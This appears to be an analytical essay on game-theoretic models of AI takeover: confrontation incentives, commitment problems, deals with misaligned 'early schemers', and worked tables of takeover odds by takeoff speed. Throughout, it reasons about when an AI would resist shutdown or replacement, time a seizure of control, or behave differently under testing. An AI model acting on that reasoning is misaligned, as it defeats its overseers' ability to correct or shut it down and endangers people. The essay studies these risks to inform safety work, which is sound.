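Saklakov calls the second value minus the first the confrontation incentive, Δ. For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward, and control is worth 99 before subtracting what the AI loses by seizing it. Seizing control is worthwhile if that loss is less than about 49 periods of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, the limit is 3.7 periods. With γ = 0.5, the AI would not seize control even if it lost nothing by doing so and faced a 50 percent chance of shutdown per period if it cooperated.

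People also have a choice, which gives the following payoffs.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People trust it | High for both | Very low for people, the value of control for the AI |
| People try to shut it down first | Moderate for people, zero for the AI | Low for both |

Saklakov concludes that there is no stable peace if Δ is zero or more. In that case, the AI loses nothing by fighting. People foresee this and try to shut it down, and the AI fights because it expects them to try. If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can last.

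This result depends heavily on the assumption that fighting is worth at least as much to the AI as being shut down, and "low" in the table leaves that open. If fighting is worth less, the AI will not fight people who are about to shut it down, and one side would always gain by changing its choice. People would trust an AI that cooperated, the AI would exploit their trust, people would then strike first, and the AI would give in, which would lead people to trust it again. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, each side's choice would have to be uncertain, and some encounters would end peacefully.

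Conflict can still occur when Δ is negative. If an AI under attack does better by fighting back, mutual attack is also an equilibrium, and fear of being attacked could be enough to cause it.

The chance of shutdown is also fixed in the model, although in reality it would depend on how worried people were. Suppose seizing control means giving up 30 periods of reward. With γ at 0.99, this is worthwhile if the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per period, but not if it is 0.1 percent. If fear of a takeover made people more willing to shut the AI down, they could therefore give it a motive to seize control.

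Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, an AI in greater danger of shutdown would accept much worse odds. Assuming the attempt had no other downside, the patient AI would need at least a 51 percent chance of success if the risk of shutdown was 1 percent per period, but only a 9 percent chance if that risk was 10 percent.

Takeoff speed doesn't matter in the game because the AI gains nothing by waiting, so it either seizes control at once or never does. A real AI might expect its chances of success to improve, and it would then matter a great deal how long it could safely wait.

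### A decisive advantage in a slow takeoff

An AI might not need a fast takeoff to defeat people. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that the important question is whether an AI can attack in some field better than people can defend themselves. Attacking is often easier, because a defender has to succeed every time. A fairly small advantage in one crucial field, such as biological warfare, might therefore be enough, even if the AI had improved slowly and was unremarkable at most other things.

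An AI that destroyed the economy would also need to survive without it. If people still ran the power stations it depended on, it would have a strong reason not to attack. Sotala adds that an AI in immediate danger of destruction might attack anyway, without knowing whether it could rebuild afterwards. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he also describes how AI systems could gradually gain a decisive advantage as people hand over more of the economy to them.

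These arguments show that a slow takeoff could end in disaster, but not how likely that is. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued for a similar conclusion by analogy with historical cases, but he later wrote that the argument contained a big mistake. Sotala's argument does not rely on such an analogy, but it depends on attack staying easier than defence, and a slow takeoff would give people more time to improve their defences.

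### An AI that expects to be replaced

An AI that was sure to keep growing stronger would do best to wait until it could not lose. Sotala (2018) explains in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that it might act earlier if several AI systems could each take over eventually, because waiting gives the others a chance to move first. Each should act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

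In one outcome, which he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems turn against people despite poor odds because they expect worse odds later, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI could do that much damage with what Sotala calls a major strategic advantage, which is enough power to kill at least ten million people but not necessarily enough to win.

A developer's plan to replace an AI creates similar pressure. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an early misaligned AI that has at most a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future and can expect more capable successors to replace it. The AI could benefit if a successor took control and furthered its aims, but it could not count on that, because two misaligned systems might have very different goals and the successor would have made no agreement to reward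 it.

An AI that is unlikely to win a conflict with people also has a reason to make a deal with them. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of taking everything it wants by force. People offer it 5 percent of what it wants in return for its help, and it thinks they are 50 percent likely to keep their word. The expected value of the offer is 2.5 percent of what it wants, two and a half times that of attempting a takeover. Shulman (2010) similarly argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI has less motive to fight rather than cooperate when it is unsure of winning.

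The main obstacle is again a commitment problem, but this time the AI has to trust a promise made by people. People could break it once the AI was obsolete, and an AI has no legal standing to enforce a contract. Redwood Research suggests paying the money to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. This might help, though the AI would still have to believe that the foundation was real and would last.

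People would also find it harder to stop AI the longer they waited. If they shut down an early system, they lose little more than the work it would have done. Once companies and governments depend on AI, a shutdown would be expensive, and the AI might be able to resist it. People could then fear losing their best chance to act as AI grew stronger, and the AI could have the same fear because people might shut it down or replace it.

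### What speed changes

An example with invented numbers shows how these incentives might depend on takeoff speed. Suppose the first AI in a takeoff has aims that conflict with people's, and every six months a new AI with different but equally conflicting aims replaces the current one. The chance that a takeover would succeed rises steadily from zero to 100 percent during the takeoff. A failed takeover is worth nothing to the AI. Accepting replacement is worth 20 percent as much as a successful takeover, perhaps because people have offered it a deal.

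Each AI then does best to wait until just before its replacement, and to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 20 percent. Suppose also that at each replacement, people have a 30 percent chance of discovering the problem and correcting all later systems.

| Takeoff duration | Chance of success when an AI first makes an attempt | Chance of a failed takeover | Chance of a successful takeover |
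| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months or less | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 year | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 years | 30% | 34% | 15% |
| 10 years | 25% | 18% | 6% |
| 20 years | 23% | 4% | 1% |

In the fastest takeoffs, people have no chance to respond, and the AI can wait until it is certain to win. In a takeoff of one or two years, the first AI tries to seize control, in an attempt that could easily fail. In slower takeoffs, the early systems accept replacement because they are too unlikely to win, and people often correct the problem before a stronger system appears.

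Failed takeovers are most like a war, since people are strong enough to fight back. Among the takeoff durations in the table, they are most common at two years, whereas successful takeovers become less likely as the takeoff gets longer. Whether catastrophic conflict peaks at intermediate speeds therefore depends partly on whether an AI that was certain to win would use violence. If it would, there is no such peak, because the fastest takeoffs are at least as dangerous as any others.

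The percentages are high because the example assumes an AI that is misaligned and willing to fight. Nobody knows how likely such an AI is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more.

In the example, slow takeoffs are safe only because they provide chances to correct the problem. Without those chances, some AI would attempt a takeover at every speed, because the odds of success would eventually pass 20 percent. Slower development could even do harm if it only kept each AI in service longer. *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* points out that slowing down training runs could give an AI more time to plan and act before a competitor exists. In the two-year takeoff, keeping an AI in service for a year instead of six months would raise its chance of success from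 25 to 50 percent.

Goldstein's remedies include limits on how quickly AI improves, a ban on AI that improves AI, and property rights that would let AI systems trade with people. He also suggests giving them territory, such as Antarctica. Rights and trade would make peace more attractive, but they might not be enough. If accepting replacement were worth 40 percent as much to an AI as a successful takeover, instead of 20 percent, the first AI in the two-year takeoff would not attempt a takeover, but the second would if people had not corrected it. The chance of any attempt would fall from 100 to 70 percent, but the chance of a successful takeover would rise from 25 to 35 percent because the AI making the attempt would be stronger.

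### Would an AI have these incentives?

All of this assumes an AI that plans over long periods and compares takeover with its alternatives. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith says developers will probably build AI that can plan this way, because it would be useful. He is less sure that seizing power would be rational for it. That depends on how satisfied the AI is with its current situation, how much it wants power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be. Most of these factors matter less if the AI could easily take power in many different ways, which Carlsmith thinks is more plausible in a fast takeoff.

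A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that even an easy takeover may not be worthwhile for an AI. As an AI gets stronger, it can also get more through compromise, so it has less to gain from violence. This is the usual bargaining argument, and it holds only if each side can trust the other to keep the agreement.

An AI may not place much value on its own survival. Saklakov cites a theorem by Turner and colleagues to argue that almost any misaligned AI would try to avoid shutdown. Aaron Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) says the theorem applies to most goals rather than nearly all, and only in environments with certain symmetries. Clark also reports an objection by the philosopher Gallow that an AI with randomly chosen desires would be no more likely than not to act to preserve itself. Clark replies that a goal that takes time to achieve gives an AI a reason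 to keep running, even if Gallow is right about random desires.

Clark's argument applies only to an AI that treats its goal as settled. An AI that was unsure what it should do could learn from a human correction, and so might prefer to accept it. Training might also change an AI's aims over time, which could remove its reason to fight. But an AI that expected the next round of training to replace its current aims might act sooner.

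*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* notes that an AI might not mind being replaced if it saw its successors as carrying on its values. If all the systems in the example's two-year takeoff had the same aims, each would do best to leave the takeover attempt to a stronger successor, despite the risk that people would correct the problem first. There would be no desperate early attempts, and the chance of a failed takeover would fall from 75 percent to zero, but the chance of a successful one would rise from 25 to about 34 percent.

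People might also fail to see the conflict coming. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether anyone would detect a misaligned AI before it was in control. Today's leading systems can often detect when developers are testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. If people suspected nothing, they would have no motive to strike first, and an AI that did not expect replacement would have little reason to hurry. Intermediate speeds might then lead to less fighting, but people would be more likely to lose control without a fight.
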